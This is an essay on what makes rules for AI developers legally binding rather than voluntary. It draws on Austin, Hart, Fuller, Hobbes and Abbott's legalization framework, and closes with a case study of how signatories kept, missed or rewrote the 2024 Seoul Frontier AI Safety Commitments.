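# What makes an international regime for AI developers binding rather than voluntary

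## What it means for a rule to bind an AI developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work under several kinds of rules. They write some themselves and sign others jointly, often at summits. Legislatures impose a third kind, and a fourth begins in treaties, which are written agreements between states or international organisations under international law. A regime is a set of rules on one subject, together with the bodies that apply them. Whether a regime for AI developers is binding or voluntary depends on what makes a rule law, which legal philosophers have long debated.

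Suppose one developer comes under three rules with the same content. The first is in its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The company promises there to test how much each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that crosses a stated line. The second is a pledge it then signs with four rivals, which repeats the promise word for word. The third is a statute, passed by a legislature a year later, that requires the same test and requires the company to hold back the same models.

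A company's own policy, a pledge and a statute can all require the same test, and they have the same effect while the company is willing to run it. They differ when the company would rather skip it. The company can quickly rewrite its own policy. If it abandons the pledge, it will face some embarrassment, and its rivals may stop restraining themselves. It cannot rewrite the statute, and skipping the test breaks the law whether or not anyone finds out.

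### Commands, threats and rules

The English jurist John Austin tied legal duty to the prospect of punishment. *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) defines a law as a command that obliges people to a general course of conduct. For Austin, a command is a wish expressed by someone who has both the power and the purpose to harm whoever ignores it. He called that harm the sanction, and held that to be under a duty is to be exposed to it. He thought the smallest chance of the smallest harm was enough, since a heavier penalty only makes obedience more likely. In his scheme, a statute that declares an act to be a crime but attaches no punishment does not bind anyone and amounts to advice.

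For Austin, law in the strict sense must also come from a political superior, or from private persons exercising rights that the superior's law gives them. He called the other rules that people set for one another "positive morality", and he included much of international law among them. The statute that applies to the developer is therefore law if a penalty backs it. The developer's policy and pledge are positive morality at best, because nobody in authority threatens to punish the developer for breaking them.

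Austin thought such rules could be strong. Most of modern Europe had banned duelling, yet a gentleman who declined a challenge risked the contempt of other gentlemen, so the code of honour could outweigh the law. Smuggling was also illegal, but many people practised it without shame. A rule's legal status therefore does not determine how strongly it influences conduct. A pledge that a developer's staff and customers care about may govern its conduct better than a statute that no official enforces.

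The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart rejected Austin's threat-based account of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he imagines a gunman who demands money. The victim who pays was "obliged" to pay, but nobody would say that he "had an obligation" to, because being obliged in this sense is a matter of what the victim believed and feared, while having an obligation does not depend on fear. A man called up for military service still has a duty to report even if he has fled the country, or has bribed the police well enough to run no risk of punishment. If having a duty meant being likely to be punished, it would be contradictory to say that this man has one, and it is not. Hart's more basic objection was that people who punish a breach treat the rule as their reason for punishing, whereas a theory based on threats treats the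 rule as only a prediction of punishment.

According to Hart, Austin's theory lacked the idea of a rule, and a legal system needs two types. Primary rules tell people what they must or must not do. Secondary rules settle who can make or change primary rules and who decides disputes about them. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, explains why a community needs secondary rules. With primary rules alone, it cannot settle doubts about what the rules are or deliberately amend them, and no one has authority to decide whether somebody has broken one.

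The most important secondary rule is the rule of recognition, the accepted test by which officials identify law. Hart explains it in *The Foundations of a Legal System* by tracing the authority of an English by-law. The county council's by-law is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order is valid because a statute empowered the minister, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule validates that last one, which exists because courts and officials use it. A rule is therefore legally valid if it passes the tests that the system's officials accept, and whether people generally obey it is normally a separate matter. Hart did keep part of Austin's view, because he accepted that a system whose rules nobody follows is no longer that society's legal system, and that talk of duties under it is mostly pointless.

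Of the developer's three rules, only the statute clearly passes the pedigree test. The company's own management adopted the safety framework, and no court treats a management decision as legislation. The pledge rests on five signatures, which create a legal duty only if they satisfy the secondary rules on making contracts. On Hart's account, a rule is binding when breaking it is a legal wrong, whether or not a penalty follows. A company's public promise that does not itself create a legal duty is a voluntary commitment, however sincere.

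### Law without a world legislature

International law does not fit this account neatly. Hart wrote in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of the same book, that it has no legislature and no effective central system of sanctions, and that no state can be brought before an international court without its prior consent. He still concluded that international law is law. Lefkowitz (2020) points out in *H.L.A. Hart* that readers who take Hart for a sceptic have misread him, because he denied that international law forms a legal system, not that it is law. He saw it as a set of separate rules that states accept, with no shared test of validity.

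Many international lawyers consider international law a system. Ahmad Haque, in EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law*, recounts that a study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, reached that conclusion in 2006. The system's sources include treaties, custom and general principles of law, and a small class of peremptory norms overrides all other rules. Payandeh argues that Hart should have asked whether international law has structures that do the same jobs as those of national law, rather than whether it resembles national law in form.

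This dispute matters less for a treaty on AI than Hart's list of missing institutions, which shows where such a treaty would be weak. Both camps accept that a treaty binds the states that join it. Haque imagines a world in which any treaty ratified by two-thirds of states would bind all of them. That would be legislation, which states have never generally accepted. A country that wants to host unrestricted AI development can therefore ordinarily stay outside a treaty and owe nothing under it.

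### Obligation, precision and delegation

Hart's test gives a yes or a no. Political scientists wanted something that could also register degrees, and the standard answer comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They broke the legal character of an arrangement into three dimensions:

- **Obligation** means that a rule binds the parties legally, so that the general rules and procedures of law apply to their conduct.
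- **Precision** means that the rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** means that the parties have given someone else authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it, and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can each be high while the other two are low. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed real treaty duties, but its drafters worded most of them as general exhortations and created no independent body to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not an agreement under international law. The World Bank is an example of delegation, since its member states leave it wide discretion to carry out broad principles that are not legally obligatory. In practice, the three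 dimensions are somewhat less independent than they are in theory. Abbott and colleagues call the World Bank's delegation only moderate, and add that states almost never give court-like powers to a body whose rules are not legally binding.

How strictly a vague rule binds depends on who interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade". American courts have spent more than a century defining that vague phrase, and the result is hard law. Most international regimes have no such courts, so, as Abbott and colleagues observe, imprecise norms are usually interpreted by "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern". A duty to take "appropriate" precautions with a dangerous model would be demanding if a regulator or judge decided what was appropriate, but would require little beyond what the developer already wanted to do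 if the developer decided.

Drafters can also weaken an obligation while keeping it binding. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund requires members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The scheme deliberately leaves out compliance and stringency, which people tend to read into the word "binding". Abbott and colleagues left out compliance so that they could ask whether legal form makes parties behave better, which they could not do if good behaviour were part of the definition. Stringency is also separate from legal force, since a declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. Nor does precision make a rule stricter. For example, a driver who normally does 50 miles an hour may slow down for a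 sign reading "drive slowly" but will not for a limit of 55.

### Ethics, self-regulation and soft law

Much of what AI companies and governments have written is not law, though the reasons vary. Ethics concerns what a developer ought to do, whether or not anyone has made a rule about it. Self-regulation consists of rules that an industry or company writes, interprets and enforces for itself, and the usual example is a safety framework. Soft law consists of written international norms that states or companies endorse without accepting a legal duty. Political declarations signed by governments are a common form.

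Early AI governance consisted mostly of such texts. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, lists principles that Microsoft, IBM and Google published in the first half of 2018, followed by documents from the OECD, UNESCO and several governments. Nearly all those written since 2018 cover the same six themes: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. Chesterman questions whether the principles were needed, arguing that calls for accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly amount to demands that AI companies obey laws already in force in most countries. Where he is right, a company that breaks its own ethical principle may well break the law too, but the principle adds nothing to the legal duty the company already had.

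States, firms and activists often prefer soft law to hard law. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) examines why, and argues that different forms of legalization suit different problems. Abbott and colleagues treat vague drafting as usually deliberate, because the parties disagree or want to protect their freedom of action. Soft texts can also become binding or more precise over time. States that follow a declaration for long enough may turn it into customary law, or may find a treaty easier to accept later. The ozone regime moved from exhortations in 1985 to the precise limits of the Montreal Protocol two years later, though both were treaties from the start. Until a soft text becomes binding, a party can criticise another for ignoring it and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim.

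### How a legal duty reaches a company

Even a legally binding treaty does not ordinarily bind a company, because the principle that agreements must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*) applies to the states that made the treaty. This matters for AI because private companies build almost all of the most powerful models, as Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI*. If a state ratifies a treaty on model testing but passes no law to implement it, the state may be in breach, but a developer that skips the tests has done nothing unlawful.

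A company can come under a legal duty by four main routes.

The most direct way to bind an AI developer is a statute, including the regulations that officials make under it. The legislature does not need developers' consent, and the duty applies to every company the statute covers, whether or not it signed a pledge.

The second route is a treaty that governments carry out through national law. States promise one another to regulate, and each then imposes duties on companies within its jurisdiction. Baker mentions that a treaty could instead place duties directly on corporations. This is less common in international law, and Baker expects that states would still do most of the enforcing.

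The third route is contract. For Austin, rules that private persons make under their legal rights were law proper, and Hart used contracts to show that law gives people powers as well as duties. A contract can also give legal force to a text that had none. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement. A government that buys AI services could do the same with a developer's safety framework by making compliance a term of the purchase. The developer would owe that duty to the government as its customer, and a member of the public could not normally sue to enforce it.

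The last route is through laws against deceiving the public. A developer that tells its customers it tests every model may break such a law if the statement is false, even though the law does not require it to publish a safety framework or sign a pledge. The law punishes only the deception, so a company that openly drops its promise is in a much better position than one that quietly breaks it.

### Six questions to ask of a regime

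The ideas of Hart and of Abbott and colleagues, along with these four routes, reduce to six questions to ask about a regime for AI developers. The first determines its legal status. The next four measure its strength, and a voluntary commitment can do better than a statute on some of them.

1. **Which recognised source of law creates the duty, and for whom?** If there is no such source, the rule is not binding, whatever its text promises. If the source is a treaty, the duty may belong to a state and not to any company.
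2. **Is the text precise enough to be breached?** Some commitments are so general that no conduct would clearly violate them.
3. **Who decides whether a breach has occurred?** It may be a court, an arbitrator, a regulator or the company itself.
4. **What follows from a breach?** Possible consequences include a fine, an order to stop, damages and bad publicity. There may also be none, and on Hart's view a legal duty survives that.
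5. **Can a party leave or rewrite the rule alone?** A developer can amend its own framework whenever it likes. A state may have to give notice before it leaves a treaty, and a company leaves a statute's reach only by changing what it does or where it does it.
6. **What does the regime give those it governs?** It might offer security against rivals who cheat, protection from liability for cooperating with competitors, or safeguards against arbitrary enforcement.

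The sixth question is the disputed one. A developer that holds back a dangerous model while its competitors release theirs has an obvious interest in whether the rule protects it, but theorists disagree about whether such protection is part of what makes a rule law or only a reason for companies to accept it.

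## Whether law must protect those it governs

The claim that law must protect those it governs may mean one of three things. The first is that a rule giving its subjects nothing is not law. The second is that such a rule is law, but nobody has a moral duty to obey it. The third is a prediction that such a rule will not last, because the people it burdens will evade it or get it repealed. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the other two. For instance, unjust laws have lasted for centuries, whether or not anyone had a duty to obey them.

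One example can test all three. Suppose the statute on biological-weapon tests described earlier covers every company that trains AI models above a stated size, and five companies qualify. The legislature publishes the text six months before it takes effect. The statute offers the companies no subsidy or protection from lawsuits, because the legislature passed it solely for the public's benefit.

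### Obedience in return for protection

In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that subjects' obligation to their sovereign lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. He reasoned that people have a natural right to protect themselves when nobody else can, and that no covenant can give this right away. He summarized this as "The end of Obedience is Protection", where "end" means purpose.

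Hobbes held that subjects have a duty to obey the sovereign only as long as it can protect them. By protection he meant security against violence, which a sovereign provides by keeping the peace. He did not mean that each law had to leave each subject better off. The subjects covenant with one another to obey, and the sovereign promises them nothing, so it cannot break the agreement. The five AI companies still have police to guard their buildings and courts to enforce their contracts, so Hobbes would say that they must obey the statute, however much it costs them.

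English judges had linked obedience to protection about forty years earlier, in *Calvin's Case* (1608). Robert Calvin was born in Edinburgh in 1605, two years after the king of Scotland also became king of England. His guardians sued on his behalf for a house in Shoreditch, near London, and the defendants replied that he could not bring such a claim because he was an alien. The Lord Chancellor and twelve judges decided that he was not an alien. Sir Edward Coke, one of the judges, reported their reasoning. He described a double bond in which the subject owes the king obedience and the king owes the subject government and protection, and he gave the maxim *protectio trahit subjectionem, et subjectio protectionem* (protection draws subjection with it, and subjection draws protection).

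Coke held that people born under the king owed him allegiance from birth, by an unchangeable law of nature, whether or not they had ever sworn an oath. In a passage reprinted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, he wrote that protection was due by the law of nature too. *Natural Law and Birthright Citizenship in Calvin's Case (1608)* (Price, 1997) describes a person born in the king's dominions as owing allegiance and being entitled to protection in turn. For these subjects, the maxim describes mutual duties rather than an exchange, and it does not release them whenever the king fails to protect them.

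Foreigners came closer to exchanging obedience for protection. A visitor from a friendly country owed what Coke called local obedience, which lasted only while he was in England and under the king's protection. Two Portuguese men who came to England under Elizabeth I's safe conduct and then joined a plot against her could therefore be guilty of treason. An invading enemy had never been under the king's protection, so he could not be guilty of treason and faced martial law instead. A foreign AI company that sells its models in a country is in a similar position to the friendly visitor, because it relies on the local courts while it does business there. By Coke's reasoning, it would have to obey the local rules for as long as it stays.

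Hobbes and Coke both applied the test to a person's whole relationship with a sovereign, not to one rule at a time. A company that enjoys the general benefits of government therefore cannot cite either of them to reject a particular statute just because that statute does not benefit it.

### What a lawgiver owes

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller came closer to making protection part of law itself. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) criticised Hart for ignoring an internal "morality of order" that Fuller thought necessary to the creation of all law. Fuller (1964) developed the idea in *The Morality of Law* through the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a principle. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must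 apply them as announced.

Fuller's eight principles rest on an idea of reciprocity. When a government publishes a rule, it assures people that it will judge them by that rule, and their duty to follow the rule depends on this assurance. Fuller thought that if the government breaks this bond completely, the duty has no basis. In *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, a later response to critics, Fuller (1965) described law as an interaction in which lawgiver and subject have responsibilities toward each other, and complained that other theorists "overlook the man at the bottom".

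Fuller's eight principles protect people from being judged by rules they could not have followed. They do not require the rules to benefit those people, and Fuller said the principles applied even to a legal system with mistaken or evil aims. The statute on AI models satisfies all eight, and would do so even if it ruined one of the companies, as long as that company was able to comply.

Critics have questioned both what Fuller concluded about law and why he called his principles a morality. He wrote that a system that totally fails to respect any one of them is not a legal system at all, and he supported this by arguing that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that is secret or was made after the act. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of course notes, points out that this argument works only if there can be no law without a moral duty to obey it. The notes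 reject that premise because a state can have immoral laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey. This objection seems right, so Fuller's argument about duty does not settle whether such a system is law.

The legal philosopher David Luban offers a more modest reading, in which Fuller's "not law" means a different way of governing, such as tyranny or what Fuller called managerial direction, where a boss gives orders and departs from them when circumstances require. Governing by rules treats people as able to understand the rules and apply them without constant supervision. On this reading, a legislature that abandoned the eight principles would have stopped doing the job of a lawgiver, which is a serious criticism even if courts still enforced its acts.

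Hart's main objection was that Fuller's principles are only rules of efficiency. He argued that someone directing a gang of criminals also needs to give clear and consistent orders, and nobody would call that a morality. Fuller answered with an incident from a sociologist's study of an American federal agency. A notice in the washroom forbade staff to use more than one paper towel, and everyone ignored it, including senior officials. Then an agent who had quarrelled with his superiors took a second towel in front of one of the officials and was reprimanded. The neglected rule had given the managers a respectable excuse to punish whomever they liked. Fuller argued that because people in authority can exploit others' respect for rules, lawgivers have a special duty not to. That is a good reason to call some of the principles moral, but it does not show that a rule that violates them is invalid.

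The claim about duty faces a wider problem because philosophers disagree about whether there is a general moral duty to obey the law. Klosko writes that the dominant view may now be that no such duty exists in the traditional sense. He also notes that, in the standard analysis, people impose obligations on themselves, for example by making a promise. If so, an AI company's pledge could create a moral duty that a statute does not, even though only the statute creates a legal one. Hart himself suggested another source of duty in 1955, when he argued that people who benefit from others' restraint under shared rules owe them the same restraint. By that argument, a developer that has benefited from its rivals' caution under such rules would owe them caution in return.

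### Rules that people are willing to enforce

The best argument about durability comes from a social science paper, *What Is Law?* (2012). In it, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask whether legal order can exist without a central enforcer, as it seems to have done in medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California. By their definition, a community has legal order if an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some conduct as wrongful and people largely avoid that conduct as a result.

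The model has one seller and two buyers. In each period, each buyer pays a price *P* in advance for a good worth *V*, which costs the seller *c* to supply properly. Sometimes the seller can save *c* by cheating one of the buyers, who then gets nothing of value. The buyers can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period. If the seller values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, a boycott by both buyers costs it 2δ(*P* − *c*), which deters cheating only if it is more than *c*. Suppose *P* is 10, *c* is 6 and δ is 0.8. Cheating saves the seller 6, a boycott by both buyers costs it 6.4, and a boycott by one costs it 3.2. The seller will therefore deal honestly only if it expects both buyers to boycott.

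It is hard to get both of them to act. A boycott means giving up a period's profit, often to punish a wrong done to the other buyer, and neither buyer cares what happens to the other. They may also disagree about what counts as cheating. An outside institution can settle the disagreement by publishing rules that everyone can use to predict its decisions, but each buyer will help to enforce those rules only if they cover enough of the wrongs that it fears for itself. Let θ be the chance in any period that the seller will be able to cheat a particular buyer, and let *r* be the share of those wrongs that the institution also condemns. If a boycott would secure deterrence from then on, it is worth the cost to that buyer when

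*r* ≥ (1 − δ)[*V*(1 − θ) − *P*] / (δθ*V*)

With *V* at 15 and θ at 0.1, the threshold is about 0.58, so a buyer will stop enforcing the rules if they condemn less than 58% of what it regards as cheating. The threshold is higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will also enforce them. Once one buyer fails to boycott, the other concludes that the rules no longer serve the first, and deterrence collapses.

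The rules in this model have to serve the people who enforce them, but not the seller they restrain. Hadfield and Weingast point out that the rules could even overlook wrongs done to a peasant if a boycott by the elite were enough to deter the seller. So the effect of a statute that gives the five AI companies nothing depends on who enforces it. If a regulator and the courts do, the companies are in the seller's position and the model gives no reason to expect the rule to fail. If the companies had to police one another, each would have to find that worthwhile, and a rule written solely for the public would probably give them too little reason to act.

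Hadfield and Weingast proved that such an order can hold together, but not that every legal order depends on private enforcement. A later paper of theirs makes a stronger claim, which the economics website Econlib summarises as saying that the rule of law is stable only where private people do a substantial amount of the enforcing. If that is right, the AI statute would also need support outside the government, for example from customers who refuse to deal with a company that breaks it. Those customers would have to think the rule worthwhile, even if the companies did not.

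### Hart's minimum, and laws that only burden firms

Hart and other legal positivists hold that a statute can be valid law without being good, even if it does nothing for the people it governs. But Hart also thought that a legal system needs certain rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law in chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law*.

Hart began with some plain facts about people. They are easily hurt, and roughly equal in strength, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long. Their altruism, resources, understanding and willpower are limited. If people like this want to survive together, they need rules that restrict violence, protect some kind of property and make some promises enforceable. Without such rules they would have no reason to cooperate voluntarily, and unless enough people cooperated willingly, nobody would have the strength to coerce the rest. Hart called the need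 for these rules a natural necessity because it follows from what people are like, not from the meaning of the word "law".

Hart held that a viable system must protect some of its members, but that history shows it need not protect all of them. Slave-owning societies gave masters the protection of the law and left slaves with little or none, and some of those societies lasted a long time. Their laws were still laws, and Hart thought that describing them accurately made them easier to condemn. His minimum, much like Hadfield and Weingast's, is a claim about what keeps a whole system going. It does not imply that the system must protect any particular group of subjects, let alone one as small as five companies.

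Many valid laws in modern states bind firms for other people's benefit. A clean-air law can make a factory pay for filters that mainly help the people who live downwind. Product-safety law works the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices that use AI, of which it had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, and the agency can issue recalls or withdraw authorisation. The rules exist to protect patients, and no manufacturer could escape them by showing that it would be better off without them.

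One could reasonably reply that these laws do protect firms, by giving them notice, hearings and equal treatment. The factory's owner can read the emission limit before building, contest a penalty before a judge, and expect competitors to face the same limit. These protections are important, but they only require the government to impose the burden fairly, which is much less than requiring that a law benefit those it governs. One could also count the cleaner air the factory's owners breathe, but accepting benefits that remote would leave the condition with no force, because almost any law would meet it.

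### The same rule, secret and retroactive

Suppose a legislature passes an AI statute in a closed session, keeps the text classified, and applies it to models companies released two years earlier. Companies would first learn of the rule when the regulator punished them for breaking it.

Fuller would deny that the companies have any moral duty to obey such a rule. It is less clear whether he would also deny that it is law, since his remark about total failure was about a whole legal system, and one secret statute does not destroy an otherwise decent system.

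Hobbes also changes his verdict, which is more surprising because he is remembered as a defender of absolute power. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he says that a law is a command that the sovereign must make known. In the next two chapters, he adds that no law made after an act can make it a crime, and that harming someone for such an act is hostility, not punishment. He bases this on his idea of what a command is, not on the bargain that people read into chapter 21. The companies would still owe the sovereign general obedience.

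Hadfield and Weingast would also reject the rule, for practical reasons. A company cannot avoid conduct it cannot know is wrongful, and outsiders cannot coordinate to punish breaches of a text they have never seen. The rule would deter nobody, so it could not support a legal order as Hadfield and Weingast define one.

The maxim in *Calvin's Case* concerns a subject's allegiance to the king. Coke did not offer it as a test of individual statutes, so it gives no reason to change the conclusion.

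Hart's answer depends on the country. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a retroactive criminal penalty would fail the American legal system's own test of validity. In a country whose legislature has unlimited power, the same penalty could be valid, and Hart would call it law but say people might be morally right to disobey it.

Secrecy and retroactivity troubled most of these writers, but none objected that the public version of the statute gave the companies nothing. The protection with a serious claim to be part of law is therefore the chance to know a rule in advance and be judged by it.

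### Protection against what

Companies usually ask for protection for commercial reasons. They worry about rivals who cheat, liability for cooperating, and officials who enforce rules arbitrarily.

A developer that delays a model while its competitors release theirs may lose money and staff. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that whoever carries out their side of an agreement first has no assurance that the other party will follow, unless some power can compel them both. A statute can provide this assurance, even if legislators never considered the companies' interests, because it binds the competing developers alike. It fails to do so if nobody enforces it or if another competitor can work beyond its reach. A pledge provides the assurance only while the companies trust one another. This protection affects whether a regime lasts, but has no bearing on whether its rules are law.

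Companies that agree with one another to delay a model may also face claims that they have illegally restricted competition, so they may want an antitrust exemption that permits such an agreement. They need it less if a statute orders each of them to delay, because they are then obeying the law rather than making a deal.

Legal protection from competition can serve companies at the public's expense. Fuller mentions merchants who campaigned for a law against discounting but did not want it enforced. They hoped fear of legal trouble would discourage price competition, while they stayed free to cut prices for friends and their best customers. AI companies that ask for a common rule may have equally mixed motives, so a legislature should check whether the rule benefits the public before counting the companies' support as a reason to adopt it.

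Fuller's story about the paper towels illustrates the danger of arbitrary enforcement. If a statute bans models that pose "unacceptable risk" and leaves the phrase to a regulator, the regulator could halt one developer and spare another that had done the same thing. Rost uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's test of whether the people affected by a decision keep a practical ability to challenge, review and override it. A right of appeal to an independent court would partly meet this test. However, a hearing takes time, and a dangerous model may already be in use. One compromise is to let the regulator order an immediate stop, with a hearing soon afterwards.

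### When states consent and companies do not

States can ordinarily stay outside a treaty, so its drafters have to offer each government a reason to join, such as restraint by a rival or access to technology. Two measures made joining the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer more attractive. The treaty restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it covered, and its members later set up a fund to help developing countries comply.

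These benefits are reasons to join, but they do not make the treaty binding. A state that ratifies a bad bargain has to keep it until it can lawfully leave. Under the law of treaties, a treaty's validity can depend on how a state came to consent, but not on whether the terms were good for the states that accepted them. For example, a treaty is void if one state extracted it from another by an unlawful threat of force.

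Whether a treaty lasts still depends heavily on whether its members benefit, because states usually have to enforce it against one another. Hadfield and Weingast's model fits this kind of enforcement better than it fits a national statute. A government that gains little from an AI treaty may refuse to join sanctions against a violator, and the others may then conclude that the threat of sanctions is empty.

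Unlike states, AI developers are usually not parties to the treaty and have no vote on its terms. They can lobby their governments, but a government might accept limits on its developers in return for a concession on trade or defence. Such a treaty could benefit every signatory state and give developers nothing, yet they would still be legally bound once national law put it into effect. Unless the treaty guaranteed developers notice and a hearing, those rights would depend on each country's law, so developers in two member states could face the same limit on their models with very different safeguards.

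## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen AI companies agreed in their own names to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These appear to be Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax.

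### What the companies promised

The eight numbered paragraphs of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, set out what the companies promise. They will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will also set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it had met these promises.

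The text calls these promises "voluntary commitments", although the same sentence says the companies "undertake" to do all this, which sounds contractual. A company's approach "may evolve in the future", as long as the company makes the change public and gives its reasons.

The text contains no thresholds. Companies should set their own, with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Even so, one company could keep the promise by withholding any model that gives a biology student real help with a pathogen, while another could keep it by withholding only models that can run the whole project alone.

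### Who published a framework

Three of the signatories had published frameworks before Seoul, as noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework.

Many of the remaining frameworks were published just before the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. So many companies publishing at once is fairly good evidence that the pledge influenced them, though an earlier copy of METR's index seems to have marked xAI's document as a draft.

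Other signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies and from Magic and Nvidia. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing. In early 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Williams and Freund still counted only twelve companies with frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

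The pledge reached companies that no American or European legislature could easily have bound, but by METR's count, all three Chinese signatories are among the six with no framework.

Reviewers also found gaps in the frameworks that companies did publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind said it identified its thresholds through "ongoing analysis", but gave no details in its framework. The Seoul text calls for this explanation, so two of the best-known frameworks seem to have fallen short of it. A Federation of American Scientists article listed by METR also criticised early frameworks for vague thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards.

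In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. The company first said that the release was experimental, then some weeks later published a card that critics said lacked detail. Google responded to the letter by saying that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

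The Seoul text does not settle this dispute. It requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out its promises, but it sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment. The parliamentarians could reasonably appeal to the pledge's purpose and Google to its wording, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

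### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Some changes followed failures to comply with it. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months. It deserves credit for disclosing them, and six months may well be the better interval, but Anthropic itself judged how serious the lapses were and changed the deadline it had missed.

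In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard for protecting its models from theft so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few staff members would hardly affect that danger.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that language and instead separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from a more demanding list that it recommended to the whole industry.

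Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In a post accompanying the revision, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Some safeguards that later thresholds might require were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described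 its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, mention a further reason. A company has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if it must then pause.

They object mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that admits a high risk but defends the release will probably alarm fewer people. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without matching Anthropic's new disclosures, which include a regular Risk Report and a public list of safety goals. However, Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked a goal on finding ways around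 its safeguards as complete almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it casts doubt on the Seoul pledge, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive.

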